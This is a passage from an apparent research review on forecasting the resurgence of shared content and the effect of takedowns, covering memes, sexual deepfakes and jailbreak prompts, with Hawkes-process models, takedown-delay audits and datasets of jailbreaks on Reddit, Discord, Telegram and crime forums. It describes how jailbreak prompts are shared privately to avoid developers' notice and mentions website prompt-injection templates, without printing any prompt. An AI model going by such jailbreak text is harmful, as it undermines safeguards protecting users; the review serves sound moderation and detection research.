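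Forecasts are much weaker when they start before anyone has shared the item. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how often people would retweet links, using information available at the time of posting. Their best model explained 48% of the variation in cascade size. The poster's past success alone did almost as well, while features of the content explained less than 5%. In their simulations, prediction could be much more accurate with perfect knowledge of the network and the content's appeal, but even small errors in judging that appeal substantially reduced the highest accuracy possible.

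Martin and colleagues use "peeking" to mean forecasting a process from its own early part. Predicting recurrence from a first burst is peeking, so their 48% limit doesn't apply. But peeking usually works because successful items tend to stay successful for a while, and an item that has gone quiet has lost that momentum. A forecast of its return has to rely on something that lasts longer than the burst, such as broad appeal or the number of people who kept a copy.

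Recent forecasting studies have mostly been about growth. Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025), in *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, tracked 46,578 memes, about 5% of which went viral by their definition. They measured the share of their model's alarms that were correct, averaged across all thresholds. The model scored 0.43 after 30 minutes of observation and 0.80 after seven hours, while guessing would score about 0.05. Tian, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *Before It's Too Late*, forecast engagement with misinformation from the first 15 to 30 minutes after posting. They also forecast engagement up to 28 days ahead, but for whole opinions instead of single posts.

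Rushing and colleagues (2026) studied renewed attention, but they measured past returns and did not try to forecast new ones. They also found that debunked claims followed no common pattern over time and overlapped heavily with ordinary topics. Forecasters therefore can't assume that harmful material has a recognizable pattern over time.

Adding news to these models may help little, even though events set off some of the returning rumours in Taiwan. Somvanshi and colleagues added the topics whose Wikipedia traffic had jumped in the previous week to a model that already included the year of each post, and the AUC rose by only about 0.002. Their test covered new posts rather than returning ones, though, and a forecaster can't know next month's news.

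The Facebook AUCs also may not hold for later memes. Ordinary cross-validation mixes months, so a classifier can be trained on memes from November and tested on memes from March. In *From Leakage to Fidelity*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared random splits like this with tests in which the training data always came first. When seven models predicted citations of physics papers, their errors were between 38% and 151% higher in the time-ordered test, and a different model performed best. Part of the increase may have come from the different observation periods used in the time-ordered test.

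Online audiences can change even faster than citation habits. In Peng and colleagues' Twitter data, only about 16% of the people active in either of two consecutive two-day periods were active in both. New AI models can also change which jailbreak prompts are worth sharing, which would make prediction harder still. Dogan and colleagues tested their prediction model on memes posted later than its training data, which is the safer practice.

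### What outsiders can observe

The Facebook studies used data that only the company could supply, such as how many people had seen a photo and who was friends with whom. Someone outside the platform trying to make the same prediction for a jailbreak prompt would have much less data.

| Information about a prompt's first burst | Outside researcher | Forum or chat platform |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of posts | Yes, in places they can enter, if they save them before removal | Yes, including posts deleted later if it keeps records |
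| Copies and variants | By searching the text they have saved | By searching its whole service, but not other services |
| Votes, comments and reactions | Usually current totals; a history only through repeated checks | Full history |
| Number of people who saw it | No, only a rough ceiling from membership counts | Yes, if it logs views |
| Who got it from whom | Guesses from timing, replies and public follow lists | Partly, from views, clicks and follows |
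| Age, gender and country of sharers | Rarely, and only if people state them | Partly, from account records |

Researchers need to plan ahead to collect the temporal features. Dogan and colleagues could obtain each Reddit post's score, comments and crossposts, along with its author's reputation points and the size of the community. To see how these changed, they had to check repeatedly, at first every five minutes. On YouTube, Rushing and colleagues could get total likes and comments, but not the dates of individual likes and comments or any share counts. A researcher who starts after a takedown may therefore be unable to reconstruct how the first burst developed.

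Closed groups are even harder to observe. Wang and colleagues could study rumours on LINE only because users had forwarded them to a fact-checking bot. A researcher who joins a chat server can read and date messages in channels open to members, but won't see what members share privately.

Outsiders can partly reconstruct the network features. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) inferred the path of each repost on X from its timing and from who followed whom. The data were generally collected afterwards, so they lack reposts that users had since deleted. Toya and colleagues had no follower counts, so they estimated an account's reach from the number of new people who typically reacted within six hours of its reposts. Forum researchers could similarly estimate reach from the replies to an account's earlier posts.

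On X, a user can undo a repost and make it again, and one account reposted the same post 40 times in 18 hours this way. Toya and colleagues found that later growth depended less on the number of repeats than on the reach of the accounts making them. For prompts, an outsider should therefore record how many different accounts and communities posted the text, as well as how many times it appeared.

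The forum also can't tell how many readers saved the text in a private file or tried it on a model. The model's developer could count how often people submit a known prompt, but would not necessarily know where they found it.

An outsider would therefore have to predict a second burst mainly from dates, copies and distinct accounts. Reshares per copy, the strongest single feature on Facebook, may be of little use for pasted text. The AUC of 0.74 from temporal features alone is a more realistic benchmark than 0.89, but it may still be optimistic because it came from Facebook's own counts of every reshare, on content that nobody had deleted.

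## How jailbreak prompts circulate

Researchers have gathered jailbreak prompts from many of the places where people post them, but the main collections don't record how often people shared each prompt each day, so nobody can apply the burst rule from the Facebook study to them. Researchers can use the dates, places and accounts in these collections to tell how long a prompt lasted and how far it spread, but seldom whether people stopped sharing it and later started again.

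### Crime forums, chat servers and Telegram since 2025

The longest recent record comes from crime forums. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reports 175,290 threads that mention AI, started between November 2022 and July 2026, in an archive of more than 100 million posts about cybercrime. A program sorted the threads into topics, one of which combined jailbreaks with WormGPT, a chatbot that sellers advertised to criminals as free of safeguards.

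Interest in that topic rose a few months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Threads that named WormGPT came in small bursts, with fewer than 25 at any time. These threads were about a product, though, and did not necessarily include a prompt. Some contained only an advertisement or a request for free access. The topic counts are probably too low. When Hughes and colleagues checked the program against six boards devoted to AI, it had left 43.7% of the threads without a topic, and threads about something new are especially likely to be left without one.

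Hughes and colleagues also read more than 3,000 of the threads. Until late 2024, sellers kept advertising new chatbots for criminals, but forum users mostly asked for free access and rarely reported any success. Discussion then shifted largely to jailbreaking mainstream models, and users complained that working methods had become hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to sharing well-established prompts for models they could download and run themselves. Such models are "frozen in time" because developers can't patch copies that other people have saved. They were also slower and less capable than the mainstream models, and in 2026 forum users were still looking for ways around the mainstream models' safeguards.

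Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful recent count of jailbreak prompts in *PrompTrend*. Their software monitored Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums from January to May 2025 and picked out 352 candidate prompts. The researchers could process 312 of these, and 198 distinct prompts remained after they merged texts with similar meanings. The table compares where they found prompts with where Shen and colleagues found them between December 2022 and December 2023.

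| Source | Shen and colleagues, 1,405 prompts | Gasmi and colleagues, 198 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 33% | 43% |
| Reddit | 30% | 31% |
| Prompt-collection websites | 36% | Not covered |
| GitHub | Not covered separately | 18% |
| Security forums | Not covered | 8% |

Discord and Reddit supplied most or nearly most of the prompts in both periods, but the two columns can't show a trend because the researchers searched different places. Gasmi and colleagues also designed their system to retest each prompt after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. So far they have published only a single snapshot, which shows neither bursts nor persistence, and their diagram of a prompt moving from forum to forum is a hypothetical example.

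Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels, is even less well covered. *TeleHunt* (2026) mapped 6,022 Telegram communities and classed 3,471 as cybercriminal, but it had no category for jailbreaks and left changes over time to future work. The study seldom found the same community twice, which suggests that many more remain to be found.

In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats, says people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. Aliapoulios adds that X works as a place for promotion, but calls this a subjective impression. If this account is right, a prompt could reach several separate audiences one after another, which is one of the conditions that can produce a second burst of sharing.

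Some prompts last for years. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens reports that the security company Bitsight found prompts from 2023 still circulating between July 2025 and July 2026. One example is a forum post advertising a free prompt, which had been active since 2023. Stevens gives no counts, so it is unclear whether those prompts returned repeatedly or never disappeared.

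### The first year of ChatGPT

Shen and colleagues' collection is older but still gives the most detailed account of how individual prompts spread. They gathered 15,140 prompts of all kinds from 14 sources: three subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, relying largely on users' own labels. Of the subreddits, r/ChatGPTJailbreak supplied the most. Reddit banned it in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

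To sort the jailbreaks into families, the researchers compared every pair of texts by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A common way to convert this distance into a similarity score is

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

For example, turning "garden party" into "garden parties" takes three changes, and the longer phrase has 14 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/14, or about 0.79. Shen and colleagues linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5. They then used the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with more internal links than chance would produce, and found 131 families.

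This method allows a family to change greatly over time. If one prompt resembles a second and the second resembles a third, all three can belong to the same family even when the first and third have little in common. But it can also split a family. Under the formula above, if someone more than doubles a prompt's length, its similarity to the original falls below 0.5, even if the old text survives word for word. Jailbreak prompts grew longer during 2023, so some families that looked new may have been old ones returning with added text.

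About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. The oldest of the most effective individual prompts had stayed online for more than 240 days.

These durations run from the first sighting to the last, so they measure persistence rather than recurrence. A prompt posted every week for eight months would have the same duration as one that had two bursts eight months apart. The dates of individual posts wouldn't help much either, because the 131 families average only about 11 of the 1,405 prompts each, and the Facebook rule requires at least 10 shares in one day.

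### From forums to websites

Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord. They usually reached websites last, with an average delay of 23 days. The earliest of the large families appeared on one subreddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other subreddits and Discord about a month later.

Both delays are close to the typical one-month gap between bursts on Facebook, but they measure the time until a family arrived on a website. Its arrival shows only that somebody posted it there, and interest on Reddit may have been steady the whole time. Arrival in a new place could still produce a second burst, as happens in Almanza and colleagues' model when content crosses between clusters. Testing this would require daily counts from both places.

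Most sharing moved from Reddit and Discord to prompt-collection websites during 2023. Until August, Reddit and Discord together accounted for 62% to 100% of jailbreak prompts each month. From September, the websites contributed more than 75%. Shen and colleagues concluded that users had begun offering prompts and models together as a service on these websites and using Reddit and Discord more for promotion. Someone watching only Reddit would have seen sharing fall and might have concluded that interest was fading.

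Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 (79%) posted only one. Posting only once is also common on the general forum r/ChatGPT, where 89,346 people posted an average of 1.53 times each, with a median of one, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026).

Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had refined and shared jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. These accounts made up 3.5% of the sharers but contributed roughly 18% of the prompts. The most active one posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

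Early involvement by one such account might predict a prompt's return better than the size of the first burst does. A person who maintains a prompt has a reason to repost it when a new model comes out, while someone who shared it once may forget it. The hypothesis covers only size, length, shape and copies, so a test should check whether those features still improve the prediction once it is known who posted the prompt.

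### Private sharing and saved copies

Public posts show only part of this activity. Prompt families that started on Discord took longer to reach other platforms, and one took 142 days to reach Reddit and 109 to reach websites. Shen and colleagues found people in the discussions asking others not to post the prompts in public, so that developers wouldn't notice them.

Private sharing would distort a prediction based on early bursts. A prompt might spread through a private server for four months before a member leaks it to Reddit. An outsider would record the leak as the prompt's first burst of sharing, although many of the people most interested in it had already seen it.

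People who make sexual deepfakes use private channels for similar reasons. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that established 4chan users ("veterans") wrote 185 of the 547 mentions of Session, a private messaging app. Some of these users directed others to Session to share material they considered too extreme for public threads, or to lower their legal risk, citing US law as a reason.

The same study gives an example of a saved copy bringing old material back. In October 2025, a 4chan user asked for a copy of a guide to making such images, and another user who happened to have saved it posted a link. Taking down the original guide would not have prevented the repost, which depended on one person having kept a copy and another asking for it. Neither would have appeared in a count of early shares.

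A jailbreak prompt is even easier to keep because it is only text, and researchers keep copies too. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks and defences, comes with a public dataset of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, more than 300 times as many as Shen and colleagues collected. Some of the sources are automated attack methods, so many of these prompts may never have circulated among ordinary users. But anyone looking for a prompt that a forum has deleted may well find it in a research archive. Whether a prompt returns probably depends less on the supply of copies than on whether anybody still wants it.

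### Popularity rebuilt from votes

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) came closest to a daily record of individual prompts in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They estimated which prompts people were using each day so that they could test jailbreak detectors, whose accuracy can fall as prompts change.

Their main source was JailbreakChat, a website where people uploaded prompts and logged-in users voted on whether they worked. The researchers retrieved 188 snapshots of the site from the Internet Archive, dating from 26 February to 27 December 2023. They filtered out prompts that didn't suit their test, which left 76. For each one, they subtracted the votes against it from the votes for it to get its net votes.

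They then found each prompt's peak day, when it received the most net votes, treated this as the day it first appeared, and discarded all earlier votes. Some days had several snapshots and others had none, so they filled the gaps by assuming that votes changed at a constant rate between snapshots.

Votes don't show how often people used a prompt, so Piet and colleagues simulated use by assuming two types of user. Novices want something that works and are likely to come across whatever is best known. Experienced users follow the latest discussions and take whatever is rising. If v is a prompt's net votes and dv/dt is the rate at which they are changing, the weights are

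- novice: v, or 0 if v is negative
- experienced user: dv/dt, or 0 if votes are falling

The chance that a user picks a prompt is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For each day, the researchers drew ten prompts, each with an equal chance of coming from a novice or an experienced user. This gave them 3,000 simulated uses. With three invented prompts, a day would look like this:

| Prompt | Net votes | Change per day | Novice picks it | Experienced user picks it | Expected draws out of ten |
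|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | +1 | 50% | 20% | 3.5 |
| B | 40 | +4 | 20% | 80% | 5.0 |
| C | 60 | −2 | 30% | 0% | 1.5 |

The method is reasonable for testing a detector, which needs a realistic mix of old and new prompts. It is much less suitable for studying recurrence, because the prompts compete for a fixed number of draws. If prompt B stopped gaining votes the next day, every experienced user would pick A, and A's expected draws would jump from 3.5 to about 7.5. This would look like a burst of interest in A, even though votes for A had kept rising at the same slow rate.

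Discarding the votes before the peak is also a problem because it removes the rise of the first burst, and the steepness of that rise is one of the hypothesis's proposed features. With only ten draws a day, a prompt could meet the Facebook rule's minimum of 10 only if every simulated user picked it.

The original snapshots might be more useful than the simulation, because a researcher could search them for prompts that stopped gaining votes and later started again. But people could change their votes at any time, and the site listed the most popular prompts first, which probably helped them collect more votes. Shen and colleagues report that the site stopped updating after May 2023. If so, many of the later votes were for an ageing list of prompts.

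Piet and colleagues relabelled Shen and colleagues' dataset before adding prompts from it, because they wanted jailbreaks that people could reuse for many different requests. After they removed duplicates, only about a third of the entries met that standard. They excluded nearly two-fifths as single-purpose role-play stories, many of them written to obtain sexual content. All the excluded stories came from FlowGPT, the largest of the three websites. Part of the apparent move to websites in late 2023 may therefore have been growth in role-play stories rather than migration of reusable jailbreaks.

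Real conversations with chatbots would be better evidence of use than votes, but jailbreaks are rare in them. Piet and colleagues searched a set of about 19,700 dated messages to a public chatbot and found 54 jailbreaks, roughly five a month. They examined only messages that drew a toxic reply from a test model, so they would have missed attempts that failed. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) sampled conversations from hacking events and from a site where users shared their "wildest" chats, and even there, most were not jailbreak attempts. Only a company with a very large number of users could expect to see the use of a single prompt rise and fall.

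### Copies and the people who make them

On Facebook, images with many separate copies were more likely to return. The number of copies is less informative for pasted text, and can mislead when one person made most of them.

The number of copies of a prompt can be a very poor measure of how widely it has spread. One example is the instructions that website owners place in their pages to influence visiting AI systems. These are not jailbreak prompts that people pass around, but people do copy them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) confirmed more than 15,000 cases and found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. One template occurred 1,463 times but on only two hosts (a host is roughly one website), while another occurred 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts.

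This is another reason to count the accounts and communities that post a prompt. In Shen and colleagues' data, larger families were shared by more accounts in more communities and lasted longer. This seems to support the hypothesis, but larger families would last longer even if wide early sharing had no effect on later interest, and that explains some of the difference. If people posted prompts at random times during a year, two prompts would be about four months apart on average, while nine would span nearly ten months. A fair test would count the accounts that shared a family in, say, its first two weeks and then check whether it was still active months later.

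### Appeal that depends on a model

Cheng and colleagues concluded that a meme's return depends mainly on its appeal. For a jailbreak prompt, appeal largely means that it works. Comments under the posts Shen and colleagues collected often discussed whether the prompts worked, and the researchers suggest that effective prompts spread to more platforms because success encourages people to share them and write variants. Prompts that didn't spread widely usually vanished soon after being created.

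A jailbreak prompt may not stay useful long enough for a second burst of sharing. The recurring memes on Facebook had first bursts of about nine days and typically returned after a month. According to the crime-forum users, most jailbreaks for mainstream models since late 2024 have stopped working within about a week. On the memes' schedule, such a prompt would often stop working before its first burst ended, and almost always before a second was due. It could still return if people were curious about it, if someone revised it, or if a new model was vulnerable to it.

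New models attract attention very quickly. According to the security company ZeroFox, a user of a criminal forum claimed on 10 June 2026 to have got past the restrictions of Anthropic's model Fable 5, which had come out the day before. The claim is weak evidence that the method worked, but it suggests that a model's release date might predict a burst of jailbreak sharing better than anything about an earlier burst, just as news events set off some of the returning rumours in Taiwan.

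Prompts for downloadable models are more like memes in this respect, because they don't suddenly stop being useful. If early bursts predict the return of any jailbreak prompts, these are the most likely ones. Researchers should therefore analyze them separately from prompts for models that developers can patch, since combining the two groups could hide a real pattern in one of them.

### An audience that doesn't run out

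The simple model of sharing introduced earlier omits two things that can keep a prompt's audience from running out. People may repost a working prompt whenever a friend or newcomer asks for it, and newcomers who haven't seen the old prompts replace people who have left.

Both effects can go into the model. Suppose that after a first burst, a fraction s of a community is still unexposed. If newcomers then replace a fraction r of the members, the unexposed fraction rises to s + r(1 − s). The prompt can take off again once this figure, multiplied by the branching number n*, is above 1. The turnover it needs is therefore

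r > (1/n* − s) / (1 − s)

| Branching number n* | Unexposed after the first burst | Turnover needed for another |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 69% | 47% |
| 2 | 20% | 37% |
| 4 | 2% | 23% |

The same formula covers reuse if r is the fraction of earlier sharers who become willing to share again. In both cases, the prompt that spread most strongly needs the least change to return, provided it still works. By contrast, milder pictures have the advantage when a rise in interest has to revive them, and the very largest cascades on Facebook recurred less often. A rule trained on memes could therefore give low scores to some of the prompts most likely to come back.

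AI forums may have high turnover. Throughout the life of r/ChatGPT, about half of each day's posts came from first-time posters. Readers could turn over more slowly, because a first-time poster may have been reading for months. Communities devoted to jailbreaks may also differ from this general forum, although r/ChatGPTJailbreak attracted 12,800 members in its first six months.

Reuse and turnover may lead to steady reposting, which is less visible than a second burst. If one newcomer a week asks for a prompt and somebody posts it, the prompt will appear about 50 times a year without a peak. A study that looked only for bursts would classify the prompt as never having returned, even if hundreds of people were using it every day.

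## What removing a post does to its spread

Deleting a post that contains a deepfake or jailbreak prompt stops people from sharing that post again, but it doesn't undo the sharing that has already happened. How much sharing the deletion prevents depends on how quickly posts spread and how long moderators take to act.

### Posts that cause more posts

*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) estimates the effect of removal with a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Geophysicists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks.

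Here the events are posts, and they have two sources. Some users post spontaneously, at a *background rate*. Others respond to posts they have seen:

posting rate = background rate + follow-on rates of all earlier posts

A post's follow-on rate is highest at first and then decays. When the post is t seconds old, the rate is proportional to

1 / (t + c)^(1 + θ)

where c reflects the short wait before people start to respond, and θ describes how fast they forget the post. This is a power law, which falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly, so an old post can still draw an occasional response. Posts from accounts with more followers draw more responses.

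Two numbers summarize the decay curve: n*, the branching number from the crowd model introduced earlier, and the *half-life*, the time in which a post produces half of its direct follow-on posts. Schneider and Rizoiu set no limit on the audience, so n* has to be below 1, or a cascade could grow forever. The crowd model allowed higher values because it had a limited number of people to reach.

A post's follow-on rate decays over time, but removing the post sets the rate to zero from that moment on. *Harm reduction* is the percentage by which removals lower the expected number of harmful posts.

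### A worked case

Schneider and Rizoiu applied the model to tweets from the second half of 2022, including 479,051 with the hashtag #climatescam, which they chose as an example of potentially harmful climate denial. The median estimates were an n* of 0.75 and a half-life of 7.48 minutes, or about 449 seconds. They set c to 30 seconds. The effect of removing each harmful post after one hour then follows in four steps:

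1. The half-life equals c × (2^(1/θ) − 1). For this to be 449 seconds, θ must be about 0.25.
2. The share of direct follow-on posts that would come later than time Δ is (c / (c + Δ))^θ. For one hour this is (30 / 3,630)^0.25, or about 30%.
3. The other 70% come before the removal, so each post directly causes 0.75 × 0.70, or about 0.52, further posts instead of 0.75.
4. Without removal, the expected total is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² and so on, which adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.75), or 4 posts. With removal it is 1 / (1 − 0.52), or about 2.1. The harm reduction is 1 − 2.1 / 4, or about 47%.

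| Each post removed after | Direct follow-on posts prevented | Expected posts, including the first | Harm reduction | Reduction without counting the first post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 4.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 30% | 2.1 | 47% | 63% |
| 24 hours | 14% | 2.8 | 29% | 39% |
| 7 days | 8% | 3.2 | 20% | 27% |

The last column is there because the formula counts the original post, which no takedown can prevent. If only later posts matter, removal is somewhat more effective than the headline figures suggest.

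Removing a post after a day prevents only 14% of direct follow-on posts but reduces harm by 29%, because each prevented post would have caused others. For the same reason, removal reduces harm more when content spreads well. A second set of tweets, with hashtags such as #americafirst, had a longer median half-life, about 14 minutes, but an n* of only 0.44. Removal after 24 hours reduced harm from these tweets by 13%.

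These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the platform also removes every harmful follow-on post, each after the same delay. If it removed only the original #climatescam post after an hour, the expected total would be about 3.1 posts and the reduction 23% instead of 47%. For jailbreak prompts, which people mostly paste into new posts, the smaller reduction may be more realistic.

The model also assumes that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread in the same way, and that nobody re-uploads the content after its removal. The second assumption is doubtful for deepfakes.

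### Where a late burst would have to come from

With an n* of 0.75, one post leads on average to 0.75 posts in the next generation, then 0.56, then 0.42, so every cascade eventually dies out. While the posts are online, a late burst could start by chance, for example if an account with a huge following responded to an old post. Once the platform has removed every post in the cascade, all the follow-on rates are zero and only the background rate is left. A resurgence can then begin only if somebody posts the item anew.

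Schneider and Rizoiu's model doesn't explain why anyone would start a new cascade. They estimated the background rate from their data and left it out of their formula for harm reduction. The model can therefore show how much sharing a takedown prevents in the current cascade, but not whether another will start.

Early bursts can predict resurgence only if they carry information about that background rate. They might do so by reflecting how many people kept a copy. If each sharer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of uploading a picture again, the chance that at least one would do so is about 95% with 3,000 sharers and about 10% with 100. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the calculation treats the sharers as independent and equally determined, which they surely aren't.

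Evidence on what people do after a removal is only loosely relevant. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million Reddit moderation events from 2021 to 2025 and found that moderators did not act against most of the users again. But the events included formatting violations as well as harmful content, and users could have reposted on another site or under another name. A picture can also be reposted by someone no moderator has ever warned.

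### How long illegal posts stay online

In practice, removal often takes much longer than a day. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used a public EU database in which platforms record their moderation decisions. They took the 2024 records in which five platforms said they had acted because content was illegal, and measured the time from posting to removal. They then fitted an exponential curve to each platform's delays, which assumes that a post has the same chance of removal every day:

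share still online after t days = e^(−t / τ)

Here τ is the average delay. The last column of the table applies this formula to a period of two weeks.

| Platform | Records | Average delay, τ | Still online after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 10% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 64% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 85% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 90% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 95% |

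The fitted averages understate how long posts stayed up, because more posts lasted for very long periods than the curves imply. The ranking of the platforms also partly reflects what each one removed. About 92% of the YouTube records concern copyright. On TikTok, the average delay was 1 day for child endangerment, 6 days for intimate images shared without consent and 54 days for fraud. The records are a small and perhaps unusual sample, because platforms label more than 99% of the content they act on as a breach of their own rules rather than as illegal.

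Much of the delay seems to come before anybody reports the post. Truong and colleagues note that most platforms report median response times of under 24 hours after a notification. A legal deadline that starts with a notification, like the 48 hours in the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, can't shorten the time before it. The councillor in the invented example learned of her picture on day 60, so such a deadline wouldn't have helped her before then.

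To estimate how such delays affect the spread of illegal content, the researchers built a simulation with 10,006 accounts and about 1.8 million follower links taken from Twitter. At each step, a simulated user may post something new or reshare a message from their feed, favoring messages that are appealing, recent and popular. About 1% of new messages are illegal. Each illegal message has a fixed chance of removal at every step, set to produce the chosen average delay, and a removed message disappears from every feed at once. The researchers ran 70 simulations for each setting and compared them with 70 in which the platform removed nothing.

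When the average delay was below nine hours, removal cut illegal content by 95% to 100%. With an average delay of one day, it cut both the number of times users saw such content and the number of users who saw any by only about 60%. The paper is inconsistent about when removal stops making a difference. Its introduction says the effect is negligible beyond "a couple of weeks", but its results put the limit for the share of illegal content in feeds at 46 days. Removal's effect on the two measures of exposure shrank faster over the first few days of delay, so two weeks may be the better guide to what people see. Of the five platforms, only TikTok had an average delay below two weeks.

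The simulation tracks the overall share of illegal content in the feeds until it stabilizes. It doesn't track whether a particular message stops spreading and later returns, and its users can't save a message and repost it after removal. Like the Hawkes model, it therefore measures the immediate benefit of a takedown but not resurgence.

### Removals on Facebook

We can compare both models with what happened to real posts. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) studied Facebook posts from 2,551 US news sources around the Capitol riot of January 2021. They couldn't see who had deleted a post, but the patterns suggested that Facebook had removed most of the missing posts. They used the history of similar posts on the same page to estimate how many likes, comments and shares each missing post would have received if it had stayed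 up.

In the weeks before the riot, the median removed post had been up for at least 21 hours. That was late, because posts overall received 90% of their engagement in the first 30 hours. Removals prevented about 21% of the engagement researchers had predicted. In mid-January Facebook began to remove older posts as well, and removals more than 30 hours after posting prevented only 0.6% of predicted engagement.

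In a later study with similar results, *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (2025), Edelson, Kovba and colleagues estimated that removals prevented 24% to 30% of predicted engagement on Facebook posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025), the data covered 2.6 million posts from news and entertainment pages in the summer of 2023, and the median post drew half of its engagement within three hours. Most of the removed posts were spam, so neither study shows how quickly Facebook removes deepfakes.

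For removals after about a day, the measured benefit is close to the 29% in the Hawkes example. But in the Hawkes model, removal after a week still gives a 20% reduction, while Goldstein and colleagues found almost none. The power law's slow decay probably explains the difference. Schneider and Rizoiu fitted it to whole discussions under a hashtag, which can continue for months as people write new posts, whereas a single news story is soon out of date. A deepfake or a jailbreak prompt could resemble either.

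### A first burst that moderators cut short

The Facebook study of recurrence measured complete first bursts. A takedown changes those measurements only if it comes before the burst ends. The recurring memes had first bursts of about nine days on average, so a removal after six days, TikTok's average for intimate images, would often fall inside the burst. None of these studies tested how this affects the prediction, so any answer is an inference.

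Suppose people share the councillor's picture 40 times on day 1, 130 times on day 2 and 260 times on day 3, and the platform deletes every copy that night. Without the deletion, the burst would have lasted ten days. The record shows a burst of three days and 430 shares, then a vertical drop. The burst's length and size and the steepness of its fall all depend on when the moderators acted. Only the rise still reflects the public's interest, and it is incomplete because nobody knows whether day 4 would have been higher.

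The burst rule can fail on such a record. Over the three days when the picture was online, it averaged 143 shares a day and a peak needed at least 287, so it had no burst under the rule. Counting until day 30 lowers the mean to 14, and day 3 then easily qualifies as a peak.

On Facebook, longer first bursts predicted recurrence, and the steepness of the decline after the peak also helped to predict it. When a platform removes an item partway through its burst, the steepness mostly reflects how abruptly the platform acted. If moderators cut short the bursts of the items most likely to return, short bursts might precede returns instead, and a classifier trained on ordinary memes would rank removed items in the wrong order.

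The size of this distortion depends on which items moderators reach first. Meta prioritizes fast-spreading content, which would shorten the steepest bursts most. In Goldstein and colleagues' older data, however, Facebook removed viral posts at more than twice the usual rate but took longer to remove them, with a median of 24 hours instead of 21.

For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, then checked five months later which were still online. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still there. Tweets with more early engagement were no more likely to disappear, and if anything slightly less likely, so Twitter showed no sign of prioritizing them for removal. The category of content made a much larger difference. Compared with neutral tweets, and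 allowing for other characteristics, removal was 29 percentage points more likely for scams and 17 points more likely for adult content, but hardly any more likely for hate.

A correction that works for one platform or kind of content may therefore fail for another. Researchers would need to know when the platform removed each item and, ideally, how it chose which items to remove.

### The people a takedown leaves unexposed

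An early takedown also changes how to interpret the size of a burst. The largest meme cascades had probably reached most of their potential audience, but when moderators interrupt a large burst, many potential viewers may not have seen the post yet.

Rizoiu, Mishra and colleagues (2017), in *SIR-Hawkes*, give this idea a mathematical form. They adapted the Hawkes process to a limited population in which each person posts an item at most once:

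posting rate = (1 − people who have posted / population) × (background rate + follow-on rates)

When half the population has posted, the rate of new posts is half what it would otherwise be. A takedown sets the follow-on rates to zero, but it also stops the share of people who haven't posted from falling, so they remain a potential audience when someone uploads the item again.

The table uses the earlier crowd model to compare two invented pictures whose first bursts reach almost the same share of the crowd. The weaker picture stops spreading on its own, while a takedown interrupts the stronger one.

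| | Milder picture, burst ends naturally | Stronger picture, burst interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Branching number n* at the start | 1.2 | 2 |
| Share of the crowd reached | 31% | 30% |
| Share still unexposed | 69% | 70% |
| Further posts caused by each post of a new copy, at first | 0.82 | 1.4 |
| Likely result of a new copy | Soon stops spreading | Can reach another 36% of the crowd |

A moderator could not tell these pictures apart by size alone, yet only the second can come back without a rise in interest. The stronger picture would have spread faster before the takedown, so how steeply sharing rose might distinguish them.

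In this model, a new copy can take off only if the takedown came while sharing was still growing. For the stronger picture, that means before half the crowd had seen it. The picture would have reached about 80% of the crowd if left alone, so the takedown would have to prevent at least 37% of the burst. The Facebook removals prevented 21% to 30% of engagement on average. If those figures carried over, only takedowns faster than the typical one would leave enough people for a second burst. For a picture with an n* of 4, though, preventing about 24% would be enough. This comparison is rough because engagement with one news page's posts is a poor measure of how many people elsewhere would share a deepfake.

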